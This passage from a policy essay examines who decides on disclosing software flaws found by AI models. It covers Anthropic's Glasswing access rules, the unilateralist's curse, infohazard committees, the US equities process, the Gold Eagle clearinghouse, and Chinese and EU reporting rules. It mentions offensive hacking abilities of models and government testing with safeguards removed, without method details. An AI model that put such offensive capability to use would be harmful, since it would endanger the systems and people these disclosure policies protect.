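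She proposes a modest remedy, in which a group of companies asks the Department of Justice for a business review letter stating whether the department would challenge their planned collaboration. The department quickly issued several such letters for suppliers of protective equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic. A letter could limit what members share, how long they have exclusive access and what they may use the model for. It would not settle whether a hospital system or a volunteer project should be admitted to the group.

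### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic responded to the complaints mostly by admitting more organisations. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, including operators in power, water, healthcare and communications, sectors largely missing from the first group. Anthropic explained the choice by saying that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

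This standard favours makers of widely used software, where one repair protects the most people. It does little for the specialised systems that worried Schneier and Lie, because a flaw in one model of infusion pump could kill patients while affecting far fewer than 100 million people. Anthropic presented the restriction as temporary. It expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools.

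The October rules did more to address Singh's complaint about unclear criteria. They list what each level of access allows, what evidence an applicant must provide and why Anthropic might refuse. An earlier version of the rules mentions the risk that a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and says Anthropic is more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. Individual researchers and maintainers may now apply, but only for the lowest level.

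Anthropic still decides who gets access. Refused applicants can reapply to Anthropic after seven days, but the rules describe no appeal to anyone else. Applicants for the highest level, Specialized Access, go through an in-depth review that Anthropic conducts with the US government. Existing Glasswing members, which Anthropic picked privately in April, move into that level without new approval for current models, so they kept their advantage under the public rules.

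In the April announcement, Anthropic wrote that an independent body bringing together private and public organisations "might be the ideal home" for such work in the medium term. It did not say who would sit on the body or whether Anthropic would choose the members. Anthropic has since supported joint repair efforts such as Gold Eagle, but under the October rules the company still decides who is admitted.

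Governments can override the company's choice, and their own choices can be just as hard to understand. On 12 June 2026 the White House barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by cutting off all users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Two weeks later the Commerce Department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again without giving its criteria, GovCon Wire reported.

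SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that ENISA, the European Union's cyber agency, had access. Techzine later wrote that ENISA had received an invitation and then learned that access was no longer possible.

### When one holder can release a finding, or block it

Even people with no conflicts of interest make mistakes, and the more of them hold a finding, the likelier it is that one of them will wrongly release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a group of N people who all want the best for everyone, any of whom could act alone. Each estimates the value of acting, with some random error. Suppose that acting would in truth do harm, and that each person has a probability p of wrongly thinking otherwise.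 The chance that at least one of them acts is then

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each holder of a harmful finding independently has a 5% chance of releasing it, the chance that at least one does is about 40% with ten holders (1 − 0.95^10) and 64% with twenty. This can happen even if nobody is reckless or selfish, because the outcome depends on the most optimistic person's estimate of the effects of release, and that estimate is usually further from the truth in a larger group.

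Bostrom and colleagues cite the hydrogen bomb as one historical example. Until the late 1970s only four governments were thought to know how it worked, and each had kept it secret. Staff at the American magazine the *Progressive* then worked out the mechanism and published it, because they believed secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a small elite. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether publication did harm. Chainguard's decision to break the PHP embargo is a more recent case.

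The opposite danger arises when every holder must agree. If each of ten holders has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a warning that would help defenders, the chance that at least one blocks it is also about 40%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, and give the veto in the United Nations Security Council as an example. An embargo group that works by consensus runs this risk, as does any arrangement in which one company holds the details that others need for a repair.

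Rules between these extremes do much better. The table assumes ten holders who err independently, 5% of the time in each direction.

| Rule for release | Chance that a harmful finding gets out | Chance that a useful warning stays in |
|---|---|---|
| Any one holder may release | 40% | almost zero |
| Any two must agree | 9% | almost zero |
| Any six must agree | almost zero | less than 0.01% |
| All ten must agree | almost zero | 40% |

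On these assumptions, a single second opinion removes most of the danger with almost no drawback. Real errors are less independent, because companies read the same safety research, use similar models and face similar commercial pressure. If all ten made the same mistakes, every rule in the table would fail 5% of the time. An adviser from another company would then add little, though one from a different profession or country might add more.

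A vote also requires the holders to know about one another. Bostrom and colleagues note that when the dispute is over disclosure, sharing the information to discuss it may itself cause the harm. They propose a method that needs no communication, in which a holder who is about to release supposes that every other holder has considered the same question and decided against it, then asks whether release still seems wise. In their model, if the true value of release and the errors in holders' estimates both have a standard deviation of 1, a lone holder should release on any positive estimate, one of two holders only on an estimate above 0.54, and one of four only on an estimate above 1.

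This advice is harder to apply to AI findings, because a company that discovers a flaw usually cannot tell whether others have found it and kept quiet or have never looked. Their silence is evidence against release only if they found the flaw. If they never looked, an overcautious company would delay a warning for no reason. The calculation also counts against part of what Schneier and Lie proposed, because funded access for more researchers would increase the number of people who hold the findings, though audits and overall performance figures would not.

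### Four ways to share the decision

Outside bodies could give a second opinion on whether to withhold or share findings. Journal editors and research funders already review some dangerous work. A steward such as IBBIS keeps restricted files and decides who may see them. Navaie proposes an infohazard committee that would have to approve each decision to withhold part of an AI safety study. O'Brien and colleagues propose a clearing house inside the US government for reports of dangerous AI abilities.

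| Arrangement | Who sits | What triggers a review | What goes on record | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company discretion (Anthropic's access rules) | Company staff, with the US government for the top level | An application | A decision sent to the applicant | The applicant, by reapplying to the company |
| Journal or funder | Editors and reviewers, or grant officials | A paper or a proposal | Usually a confidential file | The author, who can also go elsewhere |
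| Steward | Specialists whom the steward appoints | A request for restricted files | An agreement with each recipient | Depends on the steward |
| Infohazard committee | The lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside specialist | A decision to withhold | A public log entry with signatures | Outsiders, to a fresh panel |
| Clearing house | A government coordinator and the agencies it alerts | A report of a dangerous ability | The report itself, held privately | No ruling to appeal |

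Journals and funders see little of what AI companies find. Anthropic funded the HAWK attack and released the paper itself, so no editor or grant officer could have stopped it. Journals also face the unilateralist's problem, because an author whose paper one journal refuses on safety grounds can submit it to others, and only one lenient editor needs to accept it. A shared standard would help. Navaie hopes that journals, funders and laboratories will adopt his code as a visible sign of rigour, much as medical journals expect researchers to register clinical trials, but this would not bind a company that does not need journals.

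A steward can control who receives restricted material, but only after somebody else has decided what to publish and what to restrict. The independent body that Anthropic suggested in April could become a steward for access to powerful models, but it would then have to decide whose software to protect first, a question Anthropic also faced.

### A committee with a public log

Navaie wants the committee to stop "information hazard" from becoming a cover for selective secrecy. Its members would complete a five-part form for each proposed restriction. They would describe who could misuse the material and how, judge how likely and how serious the harm is, consider whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, choose a level of disclosure, and set a date or condition for reviewing the decision. A missing answer would be a reason to refuse the restriction.

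A public log would then show the level chosen, the review date, the categories of material withheld and the names of those who signed. Anyone could challenge the restriction, the panel's independence or the continuation of the restriction past its review date. A new panel would hear the challenge, and at least half its members would come from outside the original panel. For research that supports a decision to deploy a system, Navaie asks for a standing body that keeps minutes, like the ethics boards that review experiments on people.

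The form would improve on current practice in most places because it requires people to write down a reason and a date. Its main weakness is that the committee meets only when someone wants to withhold a finding, so a researcher who wrongly thinks a finding is harmless can publish it without review. This error becomes more likely as more people have the finding. A panel that also reviewed proposed releases above some level of danger would close the gap, but it would add work and delay.

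Navaie designed the procedure for AI safety research, and it would need changes to fit software flaws. Claude has already found thousands of confirmed flaws, and no panel could fill in a form for each. A committee could instead approve a general policy, such as a deadline and its exceptions, and examine only unusual cases. The full procedure is better suited to a result like the HAWK attack, where one decision covers one important finding.

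Other details could cause trouble. The lead researcher has a seat and usually wants to publish. If the log lists narrow categories, it may reveal enough to attract attackers. Naming members gives them a reason to be careful, but some specialists will refuse to put their names to decisions about weapons. Challengers must argue against a restriction without seeing the material it covers, although the members of a new panel could see it.

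Independent reviewers may be scarce too. Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment and found that none cited an independent check of its central claim. He coded the sample alone and calls the study a pilot, but the result suggests that the field has little practice in the outside review his committee needs.

### A clearing house for dangerous abilities

Under the 2024 proposal, a finder, such as a developer or an independent researcher, would report a model's dangerous ability to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can prepare, before the public learns of them. Some reports would be compulsory. The reports would cover what a model can do, so the coordinator would not have to handle every flaw that the model finds. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a developer discovers before release that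 its model is good at hacking, and works with the government to use that skill to protect critical infrastructure. Glasswing later did something similar, but with Anthropic as the coordinator.

A clearing house would warn more people without requiring anyone to publish. An office separate from the company that profits from the model would also decide who needs to know. O'Brien and colleagues recognised that companies have reasons not to report, and that no agency was clearly responsible for some of the new risks. Many of the experts they interviewed thought existing definitions of a dangerous ability were too vague to use.

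The proposal built on reporting duties in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Voluntary arrangements have replaced part of it. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. *Policy Pulse* reports that the center will test the models in classified settings with their safeguards reduced or removed. This testing gives the government early knowledge, but does not by itself warn hospitals or software maintainers.

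The same newsletter describes a bipartisan bill in Congress that would create a federal process for reporting AI vulnerabilities. Singh mentions plans for a centre under the Department of Homeland Security where companies could exchange warnings about AI threats under supervision. She prefers this to private consortia. The security specialist Melissa Hathaway has called for disclosure to become a joint national and international effort, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026).

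### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

AI companies already have a private channel for sharing information about AI risks through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 its member firms signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in AI models, threats and "capabilities of concern" (*FMF Information-Sharing*). The last category covers abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or offensive hacking. Chris Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, testified to Congress in June 2026 that the channel was in operation.

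The agreement covers only part of the problem. Much of what members share is about ways to attack AI models, such as getting past their safeguards, and a flaw that a model finds in someone else's software doesn't clearly fit any of the three categories. Each company also remains free to publish or keep silent. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) itself warns against treating information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as one tool. Companies report incidents to an authority, so a channel among companies does not replace incident reporting.

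The Forum could still help with the unilateralist's curse. A member about to release a worrying result could ask whether others had reached it and why they had withheld it. In the table above, this kind of second opinion sharply reduces the risk. But the channel is confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether members use it this way or to agree to stay silent when that suits them. The Forum also has no control over the Chinese developers of GLM and Kimi, who are not members and whose models anyone can download.

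## Decisions by governments

Members of the Frontier Model Forum can warn one another, but they cannot make anyone act. Governments can order a company to report a flaw, stop it from offering a model, or punish people for revealing certain facts. Unlike developers, they also have a duty to people who aren't any company's customers. But governments also hack, and a flaw that the vendor doesn't know about is most useful to a spy agency while it stays unfixed.

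### How the United States decides which flaws to keep

When an American agency discovers a flaw in widely used software, it can warn the vendor, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into foreign computers. Keeping it secret leaves American hospitals and banks exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. Since 2010 the government has had a procedure for these cases, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). "Equities" means the interests that different agencies have in a flaw.

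The government kept the process secret until 2014, when Bloomberg News reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had known about the Heartbleed flaw for at least two years. The intelligence agencies denied the report and revealed the process to show that they leaned towards disclosure. They did not mention that agencies had largely failed to follow the process until 2013, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. Michael Daniel, the former White House coordinator, recalled that only the NSA had been reviewing the flaws it knew of, without involving the other agencies.

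An Equities Review Board makes the decisions. Its members represent agencies that attack, defend or do both, including the CIA, the NSA, Cyber Command and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and State. The National Security Council has overseen the process since 2017, and the NSA's representative serves as its secretariat, as Gizmodo reported that year. Software companies have no seat on the board, as the law firm Wiley noted in *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*.

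An agency that finds a zero-day sends the secretariat a description and a recommendation. The secretariat has one business day to alert the other agencies, which have five to state their interests. If they can't agree, the board votes. If it votes to disclose, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to do so. If it votes to withhold, it reconsiders a year later, or within a business day of learning that criminals or foreign governments are exploiting the flaw. The board can also choose a compromise, such as telling only selected organisations or limiting how agencies may use the flaw.

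The 2017 charter sorts the criteria into four groups: defence, intelligence and operations, commercial interests, and relations with other countries. Members ask, for example, how likely attackers are to exploit the flaw and how much access it would give them. The charter favours disclosure unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, doubts that the board can judge the defensive side well. She told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to learn where other firms have built its code into medical devices or banking machines.

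The board does not review flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement or that a foreign government shares under a formal understanding. Agencies must tell the rest of the board how many flaws they exclude. Sellers want non-disclosure agreements when they plan to sell a flaw again. A company that uses AI to find flaws and sells them to several governments could use such agreements to keep all of them from the board's review.

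### What the public learns about the process

Congress requires an annual public count of the flaws that the government has disclosed. The requirement goes back to 2018, but only one count had been published when Zero Day examined the subject, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. In the 2023 fiscal year, agencies disclosed 39 flaws to vendors or the public, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws that the board had previously decided to keep secret. The law also calls for a count of how many of the 39 have since been patched, but the agencies do not collect that information.

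The page does not give the number of flaws the board withheld. Officials have claimed that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws they review. If that had held for new submissions in 2023, the board would have kept about three and disclosed 29. It also released ten flaws that it had kept earlier, roughly three years' worth at that rate. So either the board used to withhold more than officials implied, or it released several years of retained flaws at once. In either case, the size of the stockpile remains unknown, because flaws exempt from review would not appear in these figures.

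The intelligence committees in Congress receive a classified report with more detail. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Zero Day that this was too little for proper oversight. He said the public cannot learn how often offensive agencies outvote defensive ones, or how often the agencies agree.

Most of the process is also policy that a president can change. In FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017), Andi Wilson, then an analyst at the think tank New America, said a later administration could rewrite it "with the stroke of a pen". In May 2017, senators had introduced a bill to put the process into law, but Congress never passed it. The reporting law, as reproduced on Congress.wiki, gives intelligence agencies 30 days to tell the committees about any significant change in how they choose flaws for review.

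### Why AI strains the process

Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, and Daniel argue that the government must change how it decides which flaws to keep secret, because AI will find many more of them. They trace the process to flaws so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted vendors to fix them. A board that votes case by case suits serious, fairly rare flaws like those. Anthropic alone reported about 130 times as many flaws to maintainers in a year as the whole US government disclosed in fiscal 2023. If agencies search with similar models, the board will face more cases than senior officials can discuss.

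Annual reconsideration is a second weakness. At the faster rediscovery rate in this text's worked example, an attacker would usually have the flaw before the annual review. The emergency review helps only if the government notices the attacks, which can stay hidden for months. Attackers are already using AI to search for flaws. In May Google reported with high confidence that hackers had used an AI model to find and exploit a zero-day, according to Federal News Network's *The AI arms race everyone's ignoring* (2026), a commentary by a security vendor.

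AI also changes the tradeoff a government faces when it decides whether to disclose a secret software flaw. An agency that can easily find a replacement loses less by disclosing any one flaw. But users also gain less from the disclosure when attackers have many other flaws to use. The argument for disclosure is strongest where the vendor patches quickly and finds other flaws itself, because attackers may then run short. It is weaker for abandoned software, where nobody would write the fix.

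The board could manage the volume by ruling on classes of flaws instead of single ones. Agencies would send everything an AI system found to the vendor within a few days. The board would hear only requests for exceptions, and any exception would expire in much less than a year. The default would then matter far more, because it would settle thousands of cases that nobody examines. Healey told Zero Day he could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies keep flaws secret unless they have a reason to disclose them.

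Reforming the VEP would not extend it to the many flaws that private companies find, because the process covers only flaws the government obtains. The government has tried to obtain more of them in another way.

### Executive Order 14409 and Gold Eagle

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. One provision directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws with the NSA, the cyber agency CISA and the National Cyber Director. The clearinghouse is to keep several parties from scanning the same software, find and confirm flaws, and coordinate the distribution of patches.

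The second concerns the models that find the flaws. Under the order, the NSA's director decides, with the help of secret tests, when a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model". Developers may then let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. An earlier draft reportedly set a 90-day period. This part of the order does not authorise compulsory licences or approval before release.

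The administration launched the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on 14 July. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War (the Pentagon) run it with industry. The White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse was already taking in and ranking flaws. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* notes that the White House did not name the open-source groups and infrastructure companies that had joined.

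CISA and the Treasury later released Gold Eagle, software for handling the reports. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes it as an addition to VINCE, a website that CISA already used to coordinate disclosure and that Carnegie Mellon University helps operate. Gold Eagle checks that each reported flaw is real and merges duplicates. Reports that qualify become cases in VINCE, where vendors and researchers can discuss the repair. According to Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, anyone can report a flaw, anonymously if they wish, and the flaw and suggested remedy later appear publicly on VINCE.

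Gold Eagle is voluntary. Finders can go directly to the maintainers, as Calif did with PHP, and CISA describes the system as a supplement to private efforts. The government will therefore see only what finders choose to send. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that similar gaps would arise with AI models if major developers declined to take part or if officials defined covered models too narrowly.

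### Legal protection for those who share

A company that gives the government a list of unpatched flaws takes a legal risk, since customers might sue or competitors might obtain the list through a public-records request. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces this risk for companies that share cyber threat information in the approved way. But Congress has renewed it only for short periods, and let it lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025.

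The law firm K&L Gates wrote in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), published on 29 July, that officials had not yet explained which protections would cover flaws sent to Gold Eagle, or how they would decide what to fix first. In the same alert, as reprinted by the National Law Review, the firm warned that the Act's core protections were authorised only until 30 September 2026. A flaw sent in during August could easily remain unpatched past that date, so a cautious lawyer had reason to advise waiting. Gold Eagle depends on volunteers, so protections that expire every few months are a poor basis for it.

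### Doubts about capacity, security and use

In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government had overstated what Gold Eagle could do, though they thought it could help organisations choose what to patch first. Jay Gazlay, who oversees vulnerability management at CISA, said in October that most flaws can be safely ignored and that he needs proof of a flaw's effect before telling anyone to act (MeriTalk, *CISA Official*). A central office that sees reports from many finders could tell defenders which few are urgent.

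The government may not have the staff to run the clearinghouse. Gazlay said the platform was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, with AI doing the first sorting. Federal News Network reported that CISA has lost a third of its workforce and faces a proposed cut of $500 million. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. Better sorting also doesn't provide more engineers to write patches, and maintainers were already the bottleneck in Anthropic's figures.

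Pooling unpatched flaws also creates a target. The Congressional Research Service warns that malicious actors may go after the sensitive data that the order gathers in federal systems. In early 2024, hackers got into two of CISA's systems through flaws in a vendor's product. A company's private list is a target too, but a clearinghouse combines many lists. The clearinghouse could limit the damage from a breach by deleting the technical details once the maintainers have them.

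The hardest question is whether agencies may use the flaws for hacking. The NSA helps run the clearinghouse and also looks for ways into foreign computers. Executive Order 14409 does not mention the VEP or forbid offensive use of what the clearinghouse receives. Publishing flaws on VINCE makes long-term retention harder, but an agency could exploit a flaw in the weeks before a patch, or slow a patch down. There is no public evidence that an agency has done either. A written rule could require that every confirmed report go to the vendor within days and forbid agencies to use it in the meantime. The agencies would lose only flaws that they would not otherwise have had.

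Early access to models raises the same difficulty. *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model* (Uren, 2026) argued in April that the NSA and Cyber Command need access to models from every American developer, because nobody knows which will lead next. The order then gave the NSA a central role in a voluntary scheme for such access. The order calls for limits on how officials use the models but leaves the terms to the agencies and developers. Thirty days with a new model before critical companies receive it could help the NSA find flaws, which it could then warn those companies about or keep secret.

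### The instruction to stop publishing model tests

The government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used to publish some of its results. A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story and names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing results inside the government.

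The reported reason for the pause was a growing worry that people could use advanced models, including Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A detailed evaluation can point attackers to the most capable model or the weakest safeguard, which is an attention hazard. But the pause reportedly covered all of CAISI's public reports, whether they revealed a method or only a score for a model's level of ability. Some officials also told the Journal that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so the dispute may have been partly about which office would be in charge.

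Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected on 30 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He accepted that the NSA had a role in testing and asked officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". His main example was CAISI's work on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had exposed security weaknesses that American businesses needed to know about before adopting the models. The example is strong because attackers could download DeepSeek's models for free and run the same tests without CAISI's help.

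Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, published its July estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones while the American instruction was reportedly in force. The estimate gave defenders a rough idea of how long they had to prepare, without helping anyone carry out an attack. The institute still chooses which results to release, so its practice supports publishing summaries more than publishing everything.

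The pause has not been complete, as the results of CAISI's joint test of Kimi K3 with the British institute have since become public. These results served Budd's purpose and favored American developers, whose models performed much better. They are therefore weak evidence that CAISI may now publish an unwelcome finding about an American model, which is where independent testing matters most.

### The order that took two Anthropic models offline

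In June, the White House banned foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the most forceful use of government power over AI threat knowledge so far. Ten days earlier, the president had signed an order built on voluntary cooperation. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* attributes Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 to export control directives. Export controls normally govern the sale of sensitive technology abroad, but they can also cover foreigners inside the country. An online service rarely knows its users' citizenship, so obeying the ban meant shutting out almost everyone.

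The two policies are legally compatible, because Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing only under its own section on models and leaves other legal powers unchanged. But they are in tension in practice. *Policy Pulse* noted that the government suspended a model 72 hours into its release, although that model had been "developed in consultation with the US government". A developer deciding whether to volunteer its next model for inspection might conclude that early cooperation offers little protection. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the suspension would affect companies' compliance.

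Restricting a model withholds more than restricting a single finding, because it blocks everything the model could have found, including flaws that its users would have fixed. Security teams lost a tool in the middle of their work. The measure would have been easier to defend if officials had published at least a summary of the danger and an end date. *Policy Pulse* complained that export control had none of the openness that people who handle software flaws had spent two decades building, and that those affected could neither see the process nor comment on it.

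The restriction eased after the Commerce Department readmitted some partners to Mythos 5 in late June. Fable 5 was available again by September, though the government still helps review applicants for the highest level of access to Anthropic's models. Outsiders cannot tell whether the June restriction prevented any harm, or what would lead officials to impose another.

### Nuclear information that is secret from the start

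For nuclear weapons, the United States has a much older and broader rule. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, "Restricted Data" means all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing the special materials they need, and on using those materials to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. The definition does not depend on who produced the data, so information is classified from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

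Read literally, the definition covers a weapon design that a language model writes for a student. Punishing someone is harder, because prosecutors must show that a person disclosed the data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign country, or with reason to believe that it would be used that way. A model has no legal intent, so any case would have to concern its user or developer. A developer could claim to have had no reason to suspect anything if it had never tested its model on the subject, but not if it had tested the model and found a problem. The rule might therefore discourage the tests that would show whether a filter is needed.

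A private company can't tell whether a plausible nuclear weapon design is correct, because the information needed to check it is classified. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the American nuclear arsenal. The agency tested Anthropic's models and helped build a filter for nuclear conversations.

No higher court has decided whether the rule is constitutional. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily barred the *Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, whose author had worked from unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, so the appeals court never ruled. The First Amendment's protection of free speech creates a strong presumption against blocking publication in advance, which the Supreme Court had applied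 in the Pentagon Papers case in 1971. Critics also object that the Act covers ideas a private person derives from public facts.

Courts have also not settled whether an AI model's output counts as speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit about a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it did. Even if other courts rule that output is not speech, a person who publishes it is speaking. The government would probably find it easier to make a developer install a filter than to stop a journalist from publishing what the filter missed.

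The law has no similar rule for pathogens, ciphers or software flaws. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep a patent application secret, but a company can avoid this by not applying. Extending the nuclear rule to these fields would stop software maintainers, cryptographers and DNA companies from repairing weaknesses that no one could legally describe to them. The rule does not do this harm in the nuclear field, because few private people need a bomb design to protect themselves.

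### Reporting to the state in China and the European Union

Gold Eagle relies on volunteers, but China and the European Union make some reporting mandatory. China's rules on flaws in network products took effect on 1 September 2021. A company that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, normally long before a patch exists. The rules encourage independent researchers to report flaws to the ministry but do not require it. Researchers generally may not reveal a flaw before the maker has a fix, may not release tools designed to exploit it, and may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the maker.

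The last limit affects how AI findings are handled internationally. A Chinese researcher who found a flaw like PHP's could tell the PHP developers, but apparently could not tell the foreign distributors who package PHP for their users. The authorities have also enforced the duty to report. When an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in the logging tool Log4j in 2021, he told its maintainers, as coordinated disclosure recommends. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

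Western researchers suspect that the reports feed Chinese hacking. A 2023 study for the Atlantic Council traced them from the ministry's database to bodies connected with the Ministry of State Security, which conducts espionage. This shows that the agency can obtain the reports, but linking a particular attack to a particular report is much harder. DeSombre Bernsen (2025), in *Crash (exploit) and burn*, calls zero-days a strategic resource for both countries and says China's effort to reshape the market for them began in 2016, several years before the reporting rule. American agencies also keep flaws for espionage, but they have no legal right to every vendor's unpatched flaws.

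The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, imposes a narrower duty. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a flaw in their products once they know attackers are actively exploiting it. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a remedy becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the Union's cyber agency.

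| | Gold Eagle (United States) | Chinese rules | Cyber Resilience Act (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Nobody | Makers of network products | Makers of digital products |
| Which flaws | Whatever finders send | Any flaw the maker learns of | Flaws that attackers are exploiting |
| First deadline | None | Two days | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | CISA and the Treasury | Industry ministry | National response team and ENISA |

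Under the European rule, most AI-found flaws never reach the government, because nobody is exploiting them. Anthropic's thousands of reports of unpatched flaws would create no duty to notify until an attack began. A flaw under attack is less valuable to a spy agency, since someone else already has it and a patch should follow soon. It can still be hard to tell when the duty begins. The Act requires reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited the flaw in a system without the owner's permission, and a single attempt on a decoy computer, like the one Amazon logged four days before the PHP disclosure, may not be enough.

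In 2023, dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the draft Act. They warned that quickly sharing details of unpatched flaws with many governments would make leaks and misuse more likely, and asked lawmakers to ban the use of reports for surveillance or attack. Under the adopted text, a national team may temporarily withhold a report from other countries when passing it on would be too risky. This can reduce the risk of leaks because fewer people know about the flaw, but it does not determine what the first recipient may do with the report.

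The Chinese rule gives a government the most early knowledge of flaws and the European rule the least. How much Gold Eagle gives depends on how many finders trust it. If AI companies thought a government would pass their reports to its hacking teams, they would have good reason to report only to maintainers. In Schneier on Security, the abstract of Melissa Hathaway's article describes a growing tension between offensive and defensive interests as both the United States and China gain AI that finds flaws. A government's promise not to exploit reported flaws would be more useful if other countries made it too, though they could not easily verify each other's compliance.

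### Public authority and outside review

Governments have a legitimate claim to decide some of these questions. A company has no mandate to choose which countries' hospitals get a patch first, and it cannot tell other organisations to act. Few people would take a tax office offline on the advice of an AI company that had found the flaw with its own product. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*, after the PHP flaws emerged the NSA advised organisations that could not patch immediately to take their websites offline. Japan's prime minister told the public to prepare to patch.

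The case for letting governments decide depends on officials acting in the public's interest and answering for the result. The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) includes officials who defend systems as well as those who attack them, so a second opinion comes from someone with a different job, which is better than one from a similar company. But the public cannot see how often the defenders' view prevails. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre, which warns the public about flaws, is part of GCHQ, which also hacks. Both arrangements have a practical advantage because the best attackers understand weaknesses well, but they also leave the same institution to judge a conflict in which it has a stake.

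Some secrecy is unavoidable, since naming a retained flaw would make it useless to the agency and point criminals to it. Publishing totals carries much less risk. Anthropic publishes how many of its findings have passed each stage, from suspected flaw to patch, while the American government has published one year's disclosures and nothing about the flaws it kept. After a delay of a year or two, the government could release the number of flaws retained, the number exempt from review and the split of votes without identifying any program. It could also publish how many retained flaws others also found, which would help outsiders test the assumption behind every decision to withhold, that nobody else will find the flaw.

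Totals would not show whether individual decisions were sound, so someone outside the agencies would need access to the cases. A small panel with security clearances, including people who have maintained widely used software, could examine a sample each year and report to Congress on whether the board had followed its own criteria. It could also check what happens to flaws sent to Gold Eagle and, after a fixed number of days, review emergency restrictions like the one in June. Its members could not publish the evidence, so the public would still have to trust them, as readers must trust the scientists IBBIS admits to its restricted files. But the panel's members would have no stake in exploiting flaws or selling models.
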